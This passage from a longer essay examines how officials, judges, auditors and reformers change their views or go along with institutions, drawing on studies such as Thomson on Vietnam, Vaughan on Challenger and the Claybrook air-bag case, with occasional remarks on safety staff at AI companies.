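Freeman, reviewing the book, connects these women with the many new laws that benefited women in the early 1970s. Once feminists outside the government had created a visible demand, feminists inside it used their positions and knowledge to write the laws, and then the regulations that put them into effect. Luxemburg's objection to Millerand's appointment applies less well here, because a federal official does not answer publicly for the whole government as a minister does. The movement could keep criticising the administration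 without attacking its own members.

The book is good evidence that people can hold a government post for years and remain reformers, but it doesn't show how often they do. Banaszak found the women by snowball sampling, which means asking each person to suggest others. Feminists who were still active would have remembered one another, but a woman who started with the same convictions, lost interest after five years and dropped her old friends would have been much harder to find. No one surveyed these women before they entered government, either. Some may have changed their views on tactics or particular policies while remaining feminists, and a study of their activism might miss this.

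### Judges with nothing left to win

Officials and foremen have superiors who can promote them, so it is hard to tell whether they have changed their beliefs or are protecting their careers. Justices of the US Supreme Court have much less reason to please anyone, because they serve for life and are nearly impossible to remove for political reasons. Many commentators have therefore assumed that a justice who arrives as a conservative or a liberal will remain one.

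*Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) tested the assumption on the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms since 1937. Its statistical model places each justice on a liberal-to-conservative scale for every term, based on how they voted and with whom. A simple count of liberal votes would mislead because the cases change from year to year. The model handles this partly by using justices whose careers overlapped. Earl Warren and Antonin Scalia never sat together, but both sat with William Brennan, so the model can place them on the same scale.

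All but four of the 26 justices drifted. Twelve became more liberal, seven became more conservative, and three moved in both directions at different times. Most justices shifted within their first ten years, so the presidents who appointed them could predict their votes fairly well at first but much less well later.

Harry Blackmun made the largest public shift. In 1972 he dissented when the Supreme Court struck down existing death penalty laws, and in 1994 he announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". Between those years, he told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before. Hugo Black, who became more conservative, also denied that his philosophy had changed. Studies that rely on interviews may miss such shifts, because people may not notice that their own views have changed.

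The timing varied. Warren became more liberal after his first two terms and then stayed where he was. David Souter, whom President George H. W. Bush had expected to be a conservative, moved left for most of his career. Felix Frankfurter started slightly left of centre in the 1938 term, began moving right almost at once and finished as one of the most conservative members of the Court.

William Rehnquist's career comes closest to testing the effect of promotion. He joined the Court in the early 1970s as its most conservative member and became chief justice in 1986. In every term after that, his votes were significantly more liberal than in 1985. A chief justice who votes with the majority decides who writes the Court's opinion, which gives him a reason to join majorities he might once have opposed. The promotion seems to have changed Rehnquist's votes, but its effect cannot be separated from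 that of Scalia's arrival on the Court at the same time. Meinke and Scott argue in *Collegial Influence and Judicial Voting Change* that the arrival of a new colleague makes the remaining justices change their votes more often.

It is also unclear how much of the drift is a change of belief, since a justice may vote differently to win over a colleague. Epstein and colleagues explain that if all the justices appear to move equally in one direction, the model attributes this to the cases and not to the justices. If service on the Court drew all nine members the same way at the same time, the scores would not show it. Farnsworth (2007), in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*, examines what these scores can and cannot establish, with particular attention to drift.

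The scores also start in a justice's first term, so they can't show a change from before the appointment, and there is no comparison with similar lawyers who never joined the Court. People with strong opinions may change over twenty or thirty years whatever post they hold. Still, the study is a reason not to treat every change in an official as surrender to pressure, because the justices were experienced lawyers with secure jobs and changed anyway.

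### Who changes, and in which direction?

| Group | Who controls the post | Commitment on arrival | Ties outside the post | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foremen | Managers | No cause to advance | Left the union | Clear shift towards management, mostly reversed on return |
| Union stewards | Union members | Varied | Still worked beside the members | Smaller shift towards the union |
| Members of the European Parliament | National parties and voters | Party loyalty | Strong | Little sign of change |
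| Senior Commission officials | The Commission, with influence from governments | Views formed at home | Mixed | Little change, perhaps more among those who joined young |
| Feminists in federal posts | Senior officials and politicians | Strong | Continued activism | Remained reformers, though the study sought out activists |
| Supreme Court justices | Nobody, once appointed | Often strong | Varied | Most drifted, in both directions |

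Dependence on superiors seems to affect the direction in which people change more than whether they change. Foremen moved towards the managers who had promoted them, and stewards towards the union that had elected them. Members of the European Parliament depend on their parties at home and moved little towards Brussels. The justices, who depended on nobody, moved in different directions. This pattern could be a coincidence, since there are only six groups and they differ in many other ways. The feminist officials don't fit it well, since they kept their aims under superiors who often did not share them, but Banaszak would probably not have met the ones who gave in.

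Prior commitment gives only limited protection against a change in beliefs. It helps explain why Commission officials kept the views they had formed in their own countries, and why the effect of service looked stronger in people who joined young. But most justices had formed opinions about the law over decades before joining the Court, and most of them still drifted. Commitment may slow a change without preventing it, in which case a reformer who still holds their original views after two years might not hold them after fifteen.

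Lasting ties to people outside the institution are the explanation that best fits the evidence, although none of these studies measured them directly. The foremen lost their union membership when they took the post, and their views changed the most. The stewards still worked beside the people they represented, and the feminist officials stayed active in a movement that was making demands on their employer. Such ties may keep people's views in place, or people whose views are already changing may let their old friendships lapse. To tell which, a study would have to record both friendships and opinions before the appointment and several times afterwards. Nobody has yet done this for the safety staff of an AI company.

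## How do doubters inside an institution come to go along?

James Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) describes from the inside the meetings in which officials changed their views. Surveys taken years apart can record such changes, but they miss the meetings. Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States went from limited involvement in Vietnam to full-scale war. By early 1965 he had growing doubts about the policy, and he stayed for about another year.

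Thomson wanted to know where the government's experts and doubters had been. Many had no part in the decisions. As Vietnam became a more sensitive issue, senior generalists took it over from the specialists, and "can-do guys" replaced experts who had grown pessimistic. This selection kept many doubters out of the decisions, but some kept their posts and their access to the president, and Thomson tried to explain why they made so little difference.

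### Saving influence for later

An official in Washington depended on what colleagues called his effectiveness, a mixture of training, style and connections. The worst thing they could whisper about him was that he was losing his effectiveness. Objecting to a policy reduced it, so an official who disagreed would let one decision pass to have more influence over the next. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. It discouraged people from objecting inside the government and from resigning to object publicly. Even wealthy and famous men whose place in history was secure kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power.

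Doubters can have sound reasons to stay silent in order to keep their influence. Suppose an official believes that objecting has a 10 per cent chance of preventing a harm, which would be worth 1, but will reduce her influence over nine later decisions by 20 per cent. If full influence over each decision is worth 0.1, then by her estimates objecting has an expected benefit of 0.1 and a loss of 0.18, so she does better to stay silent.

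gain from speaking = 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

cost of speaking = 0.20 × 9 × 0.1 = 0.18

She does better by staying silent. What she loses by speaking up falls by 0.02 with each decision that passes, so it equals what she gains when five are left, and speaking up is the better choice when fewer than five remain. An official with a fixed term would therefore keep quiet at first and speak up near the end. But if a new decision arrives whenever an old one is settled, there are always nine left, and speaking up never becomes the better choice. AI companies release new models every few months, so their safety staff have no obvious last decision either.

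The answer changes easily when the assumptions do:

| Assumption | Gain from speaking | Cost of speaking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.10 | 0.18 | Silence |
| The objection has only a 5 per cent chance | 0.05 | 0.18 | Silence |
| The harm is twice as large | 0.20 | 0.18 | Speaking |
| Objecting costs 10 per cent of her influence | 0.10 | 0.09 | Speaking |
| She may lose her influence anyway | 0.10 | 0.07 | Speaking |
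| Her influence works only through objections | 0.10 | 0.09 | Speaking |

Officials can lose influence for reasons unrelated to their objections, such as an election or a new boss. In the table, the assumed chance of this is one in five before each later decision. This lowers the total value of the nine decisions to her from 0.9 to about 0.35. Even an endless series would be worth only 0.4, and a fifth of that is 0.08, so she should speak now however many decisions lie ahead.

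The most important assumption is that she can use her influence without objecting. In the starting case, her influence is worth 0.1 on every later decision, which is reasonable if she can improve those decisions quietly, for example by drafting the options. But suppose she can make a difference only by objecting. At full influence, she has a 10 per cent chance of preventing a harm of 1 at each of ten decisions, and each objection uses up a fifth of her remaining influence. If she objects every time, she can expect to prevent 0.45 of harm. If she waits for the last decision, she can expect to prevent 0.10, or nothing if there is no last decision. Objecting is now right every time, because her influence over later decisions is always worth less than 0.5, and a fifth of that is less than the 0.10 she gains by objecting.

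To tell patience from the trap, we can look at what the silent official achieved in the meantime. Thomson's own example is not encouraging. In September 1965, when he had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, he fought to have a question mark added to the title but lost.

### Why officials put off resigning

The economist Albert Hirschman drew on Thomson's essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad product, an official who resigns over a war can't escape its effects, because she still lives in the country fighting it. She also gives up her chance to moderate the policy.

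Hirschman noticed that as a government's policy gets worse and more dangerous, it seems more important to have someone sensible inside the government. An official who thinks this way will therefore feel most needed when she has the best reason to leave.

Thomson pointed out that American officials had a further reason to stay. They have no seat in the legislature to return to if they resign, whereas a minister in a parliamentary system can go back to parliament and carry on the argument there.

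Thomson's silent officials fit neither of Hirschman's categories well, since they did not leave and seldom complained. In *The Great Wall of Silence*, Brito Vieira (2020) criticises Hirschman's model for neglecting silence, which she treats as a third option. Her subject is authoritarian regimes, where she notes that the quiet departure of prominent dissenters can relieve pressure from within. Resigning may therefore achieve no more than staying if the official who leaves doesn't say why. Neither Hirschman nor Thomson compared officials who resigned in protest with similar ones who stayed, so they explain why officials hesitate but don't show which choice does more good.

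### The official devil's advocate

Colleagues often welcomed the Vietnam doubters who did speak. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, opposed the escalation of the war, and the administration encouraged him to act as its in-house devil's advocate, asking him from time to time to make his case. The escalation continued, but Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and the others felt they had given the case against the war a full hearing. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with the words "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that being called his employer's "favorite dove" gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance.

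Thomson named this process the domestication of dissenters. It satisfied the dissenter's wish to stay in the group and the other members' wish for a clear conscience. Hirschman explained that it also weakened the dissenter, because colleagues who know what he will say can discount it in advance. If he keeps coming back after losing, they also stop worrying that he will resign, and that worry was his best means of pressure.

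We can't tell from Ball's case how much influence he lost. Thomson accepted that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966. An official dissenter also has advantages, including a regular place on the agenda and some protection from being called disloyal. The role might have mattered more if Ball had been able to delay a decision until someone answered his objections.

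The government also used doubters to calm outside critics, rather than co-opting those critics. As protests grew, officials needed people who could talk to the critics, and they thought the doubters would do it best. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia at the White House, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. He drafted replies to important critics and met delegations of Quakers, clergymen, academics and housewives. Thomson's regular visitors came from the Women's Strike for Peace. Both men were told to keep such people from bothering busy policy-makers, who usually had no doubts. Someone who does this all week has little time to argue about the policy, even if he is sincere when he tells visitors that he understands their concerns.

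The doubters' attempts at compromise could also backfire. In late 1964 and early 1965, some State Department planners who opposed bombing North Vietnam proposed sending American ground troops to the South instead, as something to bargain away at an early peace conference. Other officials who wanted peace supported bombing because they hoped it would get Hanoi to negotiate. Military men who firmly opposed another land war in Asia supported it too. Each group had offered a concession to avoid what it thought was worse, but by late 1965, Thomson wrote, the United States had both the bombing and the troops, and no negotiations in sight.

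Much of this rests on one man's memory of a war that had become unpopular by the time he published, so he had reason to remember himself and his friends as doubters. But his account is often unflattering to them, which makes it easier to believe, and he admits to his own wishful thinking. After the air strikes began, he and others got through 1965 and 1966 by telling themselves there would be a peace conference within six months.

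### When damage becomes normal

Thomson's doubters kept their doubts but failed to act on them. Other people's idea of what is acceptable changes until they no longer see anything to object to. Thomson saw this among the men in charge of Vietnam policy. Someone who has taken part in a decision acquires a stake in it, and the stake grows with every later decision that builds on the first. He may be able to change his mind early on, but later he would have to repudiate a series of his own choices. Tiredness makes this worse, and Thomson thought it the most underrated factor in foreign policy. Many of the policy-makers had been in their jobs for four to seven years, and he believed that exhaustion had deprived them of their imagination and sense of proportion.

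The best-known study of a moving standard concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the seals. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the official documents and interviewed people who had taken part. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had at first suspected them of knowingly breaking the rules to keep to the schedule.

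Vaughan found a sequence that repeated over several years. A shuttle came back with unexpected damage to a seal, and engineers reported a possible danger. They used tests and calculations to see how much damage a seal could take, and found a margin of safety. A formal review then classed the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. The next time a seal came back with similar damage, it was within the range the engineers had already accepted, so only worse damage would cause alarm, even though the original design had allowed for none. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

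On the evening before the Challenger launch, with unusually cold weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay. They feared that the rubber seals in the booster joints would work too slowly in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. Over years of reviews, NASA and Thiokol had judged the joint an acceptable risk, so the engineers now had to prove that it wasn't.

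Vaughan's explanation allows for schedule pressure, which she thought had become part of how people at NASA judged ordinary risks. Its weakness is that she studied only one programme, which she chose because it ended in disaster. Engineers working on any complicated machine accept many small departures from the design, most of which do no harm. Nobody has counted how often the same sequence of reviews led to a correct decision.

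The shuttle had already flown 24 times without losing a crew, which offered some reassurance but was weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. If the true chance of disaster on each flight had been 1 in 25, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 38 per cent of the time.

### Do small steps make large ones easier?

*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies comparing people who reach a serious wrong gradually with others who face it all at once. In one, according to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. A hidden code let the researchers find out later who had cheated.

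One group of students could take $2.50 for every correct answer in all three rounds. Another earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per answer in the third. For the remaining students, the pay per answer rose from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50, and they cheated at twice the rate of the others. The group on constant pay had just as many paid rounds in which to discover that nobody seemed to be checking, so that discovery can't explain why the students whose pay rose gradually cheated more.

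Welsh and colleagues attributed the difference to moral disengagement, which means finding reasons why one's usual standards don't apply. In another of their studies, 92 people judged over 50 rounds which side of a screen had more dots, and could sometimes profit from a false answer. The opportunities to cheat increased gradually for half of them and appeared suddenly in the last five rounds for the rest. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed the data to see who had ended up cheating at every opportunity. Their percentages correspond to 12 of 46 people in the gradual group and 3 of 46 in the sudden one, so about three quarters of even the gradual group never reached that point. Shortly before the end, the researchers had asked everyone whether they agreed with excuses, such as that a false answer was all right "as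 long as you tried". Agreement with these excuses statistically explained part of the difference between the groups.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reported the opposite. In four experiments, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so at once than when they had to begin with something minor. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a game in which players competed for contracts and could bribe an official. Some could take him on a private holiday, which gave them an advantage in all later rounds. Others could start with a banquet, which gave them the advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then add the holiday. The total cost was the same. One possible reason is that players on the gradual path had to decide twice to bribe the official. The students in the maths experiment never had to make a new decision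 to behave worse, because the reward rose for the same small dishonesty.

How people are paid may matter too. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, asked 76 students to roll a die on a computer 20 times and write down the results, paying more for higher numbers. When the researchers paid for one round chosen at random, lying rose steadily. When they paid for all 20 rounds, it rose and then fell. In follow-up studies with payment for every round, lying kept rising only among students who were dissatisfied with their pay. Wu and colleagues think people allow themselves a limited amount of dishonesty and stop once they feel they have enough.

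These findings apply to reformers only loosely. The students were cheating for pocket money and presumably knew it, whereas a safety official who accepts a slightly weaker safeguard may believe she is making a reasonable judgement. People with strong principles may also be harder to lead astray in this way. In the scenarios in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, excusing a past wrong encouraged further wrongdoing mainly among people who cared less about being moral. The experiments do support one part of Vaughan's account, that a gradual change in circumstances can carry some people further than a sudden one, but they don't show that it usually does.

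### Auditors and the people who hire them

Auditors are in a position somewhat like a safety official's. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors and the public, but its managers choose the auditor and can dismiss him. In 1999 the large American accounting firms earned 70 per cent of their profits from services other than auditing, often sold to the companies they audited. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most auditors in this position lean towards the client without realising it, not because they are corrupt. The article calls this process moral seduction.

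An auditor might come to help hide a client's violations over four years. In the first year he lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor accepts that as well, because objecting would cast doubt on his earlier decision. In the third year he approves a clear violation and hopes that the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth year they are both hiding what they have done. At every stage he can choose between a certain loss now, from disappointing people he works with every day, and a larger penalty that may never come, and people who face such a choice tend to gamble.

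Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accounting firms, came to approve the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. They have no record of what Andersen's auditors were thinking from year to year. An Enron executive quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, did describe a similar experience, saying that the first time "it smelled bad" and the second time it didn't. Some people at Andersen still saw problems, however. The firm's Professional Standards Group, whose job was to hold its auditors to the rules, made recommendations about the Enron account, but top management overruled them.

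In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested part of the theory on 139 auditors from one of the four biggest firms. They gave each auditor five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle, and told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor.

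Nobody was paying these auditors to please a client, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had all come from Arthur Andersen, which had just gone out of business after a criminal conviction, so they had good reason to be careful. The effect was modest, but a single line of instruction produced it. The researchers had suspected that auditors would be more lenient if they judged the company's figures before working out their own, but the order of the questions made no difference.

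The later experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* show more directly that people can come to believe what their role requires. Participants, who were not auditors, advised either the buyer or the seller of an invented company. After giving their public advice, they privately wrote down what they thought the company was worth. They earned extra money if this estimate was close to the valuation of eight professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Participants knew that their role had some influence on them but badly underestimated it. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

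Being on one side was enough to sway the advisers' private valuations. Some advisers received a fixed fee and others earned more if their client did well, but this made no significant difference to their valuations. The sums were only a few dollars, and the 56 advisers were spread over six conditions, with about nine in each, so the result doesn't show that money is harmless or that the shares AI companies give their staff have no effect. In a third experiment, some advisers spent a few minutes getting to know their clients and others never met them, and the researchers again found no significant difference.

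These people changed their estimate of a fact within about an hour, while the European officials in Hooghe's surveys barely changed their political views over decades. A role may change people's judgements about uncertain facts far more quickly than it changes their values. If so, a safety researcher could still care just as much about catastrophe after a promotion but come to think it less likely.

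### Learning to talk like an expert

Newcomers also have to learn the specialists' vocabulary before anyone will listen to them. Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar who opposed nuclear weapons, attended a summer course taught by American nuclear strategists in 1984 and then spent a year among them as an observer. She described the experience in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987).

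At first she was shocked to hear planners speak of clean bombs and surgical strikes and call dead civilians collateral damage. Then she learned to use the terms herself and enjoyed it. They were quick and clever, and they made her feel in control. If she used ordinary English instead, the strategists treated her as ignorant or naive. But once she spoke as they did, she could no longer say what she had come to say. The language had many words for what happens to weapons in a war and hardly any for what happens to people. Its nearest term for peace was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance between weapons. After a while she noticed that she was less frightened of nuclear war and could talk about it for long periods without picturing anyone dying.

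Thomson had heard something similar in Washington. At a meeting in late 1964 about how heavily to bomb and strafe North Vietnam, an assistant secretary of state said the orchestration should be "mainly violins, but with periodic touches of brass". When Thomson went back to university teaching, he was shocked to realise that the young men around him might be some of the numbers on the planners' charts.

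Cohn was describing only her own thinking, and she held no post and made no decisions. She also learned the language and still condemned the strategy, which is evidence against a strong version of her argument. But she could leave and write for readers who used ordinary words. A planner who spends twenty years among colleagues has fewer chances to do that. This fits the importance of outside ties among the foremen and stewards Lieberman studied.

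### From climate aims to ordinary business

Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg studied how a similar translation changes the aims of whole companies. For *An Inconvenient Truth: How Organizations Translate Climate Change into Business as Usual* (2017), they used interviews and company documents to follow five large Australian corporations from 2005 to 2015. All five had presented themselves as taking climate change seriously.

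Wright and Nyberg distinguish three phases in how companies responded to climate change. In the first, framing, managers described climate change as a business matter, with risks to control and opportunities to pursue. In the second, localising, they turned the general aim into particular projects and measures that staff could carry out. In the third, normalising, the companies responded to criticism of these efforts by bringing them back into line with ordinary commercial goals. Climate change became one business concern among many, and the companies no longer treated it as a reason to change what they did.

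An employee who cared about the climate could have supported every step. A project that saves energy and money is easier to defend than one that only reduces emissions, so it makes sense to stress the savings. But an employee who wins the early decisions this way gives up the original argument. Once colleagues have learned to judge climate projects by what they save, it's hard to argue for one that loses money.

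Events outside the companies could explain much of this pattern. Australia introduced a price on carbon in 2012, but a new government repealed it in 2014, and the repeal made ambitious climate projects less profitable for everyone. The five companies also started with prominent commitments, so they had more room to retreat than to advance. A comparison with companies whose governments kept up the pressure would help show how much the managers' framing of the problem mattered.

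### What if insiders simply know more?

People who go along with an institution may have learned that its outside critics were wrong. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people with a stake in a question often know the most about it. An auditor who also advises a company will understand its accounts better than a stranger does. Thiokol's engineers had learned from tests that a seal could lose some material and still hold. Cohn could not have followed the strategists' arguments without learning their vocabulary.

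Better knowledge can't explain the result among the advisers to buyers and sellers, because they had all read the same information about the company. In real institutions, if people accept a policy because they have learned more about the subject, those who know it best should be the most comfortable with the policy. But in Washington, Thomson recalled, the experts were "generally and increasingly pessimistic", and the government replaced them with energetic men who knew less. At Thiokol, the engineers who argued against the launch had worked closely on the seals, unlike the managers who overruled them.

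This comparison is not decisive, because specialists can exaggerate dangers in their field, and senior people may know things they don't, such as the consequences of a delay or how a rival would respond. Hindsight also favours the pessimists in both cases. Someone who studied only short wars or successful launches might find as many examples of specialists who worried too much.

It also matters what happens when an insider learns something unwelcome. Officials claimed that the American presence in Vietnam had caused Indonesia's change of power in 1965–66, which would have been a major success for the policy. Thomson spent six months at the White House trying to prove it, and had to report that he couldn't. In 1968 he still listed it among the claims officials used to justify the war.

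## What did safety-minded reformers achieve in government?

Thomson's doubters could advise on the war but had no authority over it. Other reformers have run an agency or a ministry, with staff and legal powers. Four cases, three from the United States and one from Germany, show what reformers achieved with such powers. Most got less than they had demanded, and later than they had wanted. After they left, how much of it survived depended largely on who would fight for it.

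### Claybrook and the air bag

In 1977 President Carter chose Joan Claybrook to run the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for American cars. She had worked with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to get Congress to pass the 1966 law that authorised those standards, and later lobbied for his organisation. She recalled in Streetsblog USA's *The Auto Industry Went Berserk* (2020) that the car industry called her the Dragon Lady.

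Safety campaigners wanted every new car to have a passive restraint, a device that protects people in a crash without their having to do anything. This could be an air bag or a seat belt that wraps around the passenger when the door closes. White (1983), writing for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, recounted that the government had first proposed such a rule in 1969 and had since adopted, postponed and suspended it. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. On 30 June 1977 Brock Adams, Carter's transportation secretary and Claybrook's superior, brought the rule back. Large cars had to comply from the 1982 model year, medium ones from 1983 and small ones from 1984.

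Nader thought the rule's deadlines were far too late. In *Politics Delayed Car Safety*, he argued that three years was ample, since General Motors had already put air bags in about 12,000 cars. He also warned that Adams and his appointees would be gone before the deadlines arrived, leaving the rule to their successors.

Nader then turned on Claybrook, who had been in office for seven months. His *Portrait of a Citizen Activist Turned Bureaucrat* reported that she had recommended a deadline for all cars in the 1981–82 model years, that Adams had overruled her, and that she had defended his decision. She could hire or fire only ten of the agency's more than 800 staff. The secretary's aides had stopped her from hiring an investigator and from holding monthly press conferences. Nader wrote that acting against one's convictions can become "an acceptable routine", and told her to resign.

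He was accusing her of drift, but his own evidence suggests that she was constrained. Claybrook's recommendation was public, so we know what she wanted before Adams decided, which we do not know about Trittin and the waste trains. She still held the same position three years later, when, according to Nader's *The Secretary of Sell-Out*, the next transportation secretary, Neil Goldschmidt, asked Congress to postpone the 1982 deadline and overruled her without telling her. She led Public Citizen, the organisation Nader had founded, from 1982 until she announced her resignation in 2008, according to UPI. In a 2001 Frontline interview, *Joan Claybrook*, she said of the car companies that "you have to punch them in the nose". If the post changed her beliefs, the change was small or brief.

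Nader's warning about successors came true. In February 1981, a month after Ronald Reagan became president, his transportation secretary reopened the rule, and in the autumn NHTSA repealed it. The agency based the repeal on how manufacturers planned to comply. In 1977 it had expected them to put air bags in 60 per cent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to use belts in about 99 per cent, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them that way. NHTSA had earlier agreed to allow detachable belts at a manufacturer's request. That technical concession, which Nader's two columns on the lead time did not mention, gave the rule's opponents their best argument.

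State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of other insurers sued the government. Insurers had money at stake because they pay for injuries. In June 1983 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by scrapping the whole rule without considering whether to require air bags alone, even though it had not withdrawn its finding that air bags worked. Justice White wrote that an agency may change its mind but has to give a reasoned explanation, and that "not one sentence" of NHTSA's explanation discussed the air-bag option. By five votes to four, the justices also found that the agency had been too quick to dismiss the benefits of automatic belts.

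The decision made the government reconsider the rule but did not restore it. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, Reagan's new transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a rule much like the 1977 one in July 1984. It covered 10 per cent of each manufacturer's cars from September 1986, 25 per cent from 1987, 40 per cent from 1988 and all of them from 1989. Manufacturers earned extra credit towards these quotas for cars with air bags.

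The dates allow a rough check on Nader's complaint. Suppose that large, medium and small cars sold equally well. Compared with a rule covering all cars in 1982, Adams's phase-in made the average car wait one model year. The repeal and the second phase-in cost much more than that. The sum below adds up, for each model year from 1982 to 1989, the share of new cars that would have had restraints under Adams's schedule but did not have to under Dole's:

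1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.60 = 6.25 model years

The lead time mattered mainly because it let the next government act before any car had to comply. Under Claybrook's date, manufacturers would have been fitting restraints in some cars by the autumn of 1980, which would have made a repeal harder to justify. But they could have met that deadline with the same detachable belts. Congress could also have vetoed the rule in 1977, and Nader reported in *Did Safer Really Have to Be Later for Big Cars?* that he had heard department officials chose the dates partly because they feared a veto. He sued over the lead time and lost.

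Frontal air bags have been standard in all new passenger cars since the 1998 model year, according to the City of Nappanee's *Airbags and Seatbelts*. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* estimates that they saved 2,790 lives in 2017, while seat belts saved 14,955. The air bag figure is well below the 1977 estimate for passive restraints, which assumed that most people would continue not to wear seat belts. The campaigners were right that air bags save lives, but they did not foresee how much seat belts would help once people wore them.

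### Pertschuk and the national nanny

The same spring that Claybrook was appointed, Michael Pertschuk became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. He had spent 14 years on the staff of the Senate committee that oversaw the agency. Groups of parents, teachers, paediatricians and dentists were asking the FTC to limit television advertising aimed at children.

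In 1978 the agency proposed to restrict advertising to children. Westen, who was in charge of the proposal, explains in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that it had two main parts. One would have banned all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. The other would have banned advertising very sugary products to children aged roughly eight to eleven.

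Pertschuk (1981), in *Stoning the National Nanny*, admitted that he had misjudged the politics. He had assumed that few members of Congress would side with sellers of junk food against children. Then a *Washington Post* editorial called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would make the FTC a national nanny, and opponents could present themselves as defending parents from the government. The proposal was also open to legal challenge. Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, pointed out that it relied mainly on the unfairness standard, which had few precedents, when the FTC could have used the better-established standard of deception.

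Pertschuk vowed that Congress would have "to break my arm" before he gave up. The affected industries reportedly raised 16 million dollars to fight him. Funeral directors, used-car dealers, insurers and others joined them, complaining about different FTC investigations.

Pertschuk had neglected the politicians who controlled his budget. He took nearly a year to call on Joseph Early, a congressman from Worcester, Massachusetts. Early then asked him at a hearing what the FTC had ever done for the people of Worcester, and walked out. Pertschuk's staff bought three days of the local newspaper and found fifteen advertisements that reflected the agency's work, such as those for discounts on Levi's jeans, which the manufacturer had once prevented. Pertschuk described them in a long letter to Early, who praised the agency at the next year's hearing.

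Pertschuk changed how he behaved during this campaign but kept the same aims. Unions, consumer groups and organisations of the elderly lobbied for the FTC, and the television programme *60 Minutes* showed members of Congress championing one industry after another. Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the agency.

Congress cut the FTC's powers in 1980. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, lists the affected areas as the funeral industry, advertising to children, product standards, insurance and certain trademarks. The new law barred the FTC from using unfairness as a ground for restricting children's advertising, and the agency dropped its proposed restrictions the following year. Almost two decades later, Nader (1999), in *Why is the Government Protecting Corporations That Prey on Kids?*, was still asking Congress to repeal this limit on the FTC.

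Claybrook had faced a similar choice on a smaller scale. In 1977 she proposed to ban car bonnet ornaments, which could injure children's heads in a collision. Mercedes and Jaguar objected fiercely, and her agency's general counsel warned that the fight could end her career. She told Streetsblog USA that she withdrew the proposal to protect the negotiations over air bags, and wrote privately to industry leaders that she would bring it back if they did nothing. They made the ornaments bendable, which achieved part of what the ban was for.

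A trade of this kind might not have helped Pertschuk. Some White House staff were ready to sacrifice the children's proposal to save the rest, but the funeral directors and used-car dealers had their own reasons for attacking the agency. Pertschuk believed that by late 1979 the House would have passed almost anything labelled regulatory reform by two to one, however politely he behaved, though he had an interest in thinking so. It is unclear how much of the loss under the 1980 law came from his refusal to yield.

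The funeral rule took effect in 1984, even though the House had voted to kill it. Pertschuk's commission had cut it down to two basic duties, telling customers the truth and giving them an itemised price list.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

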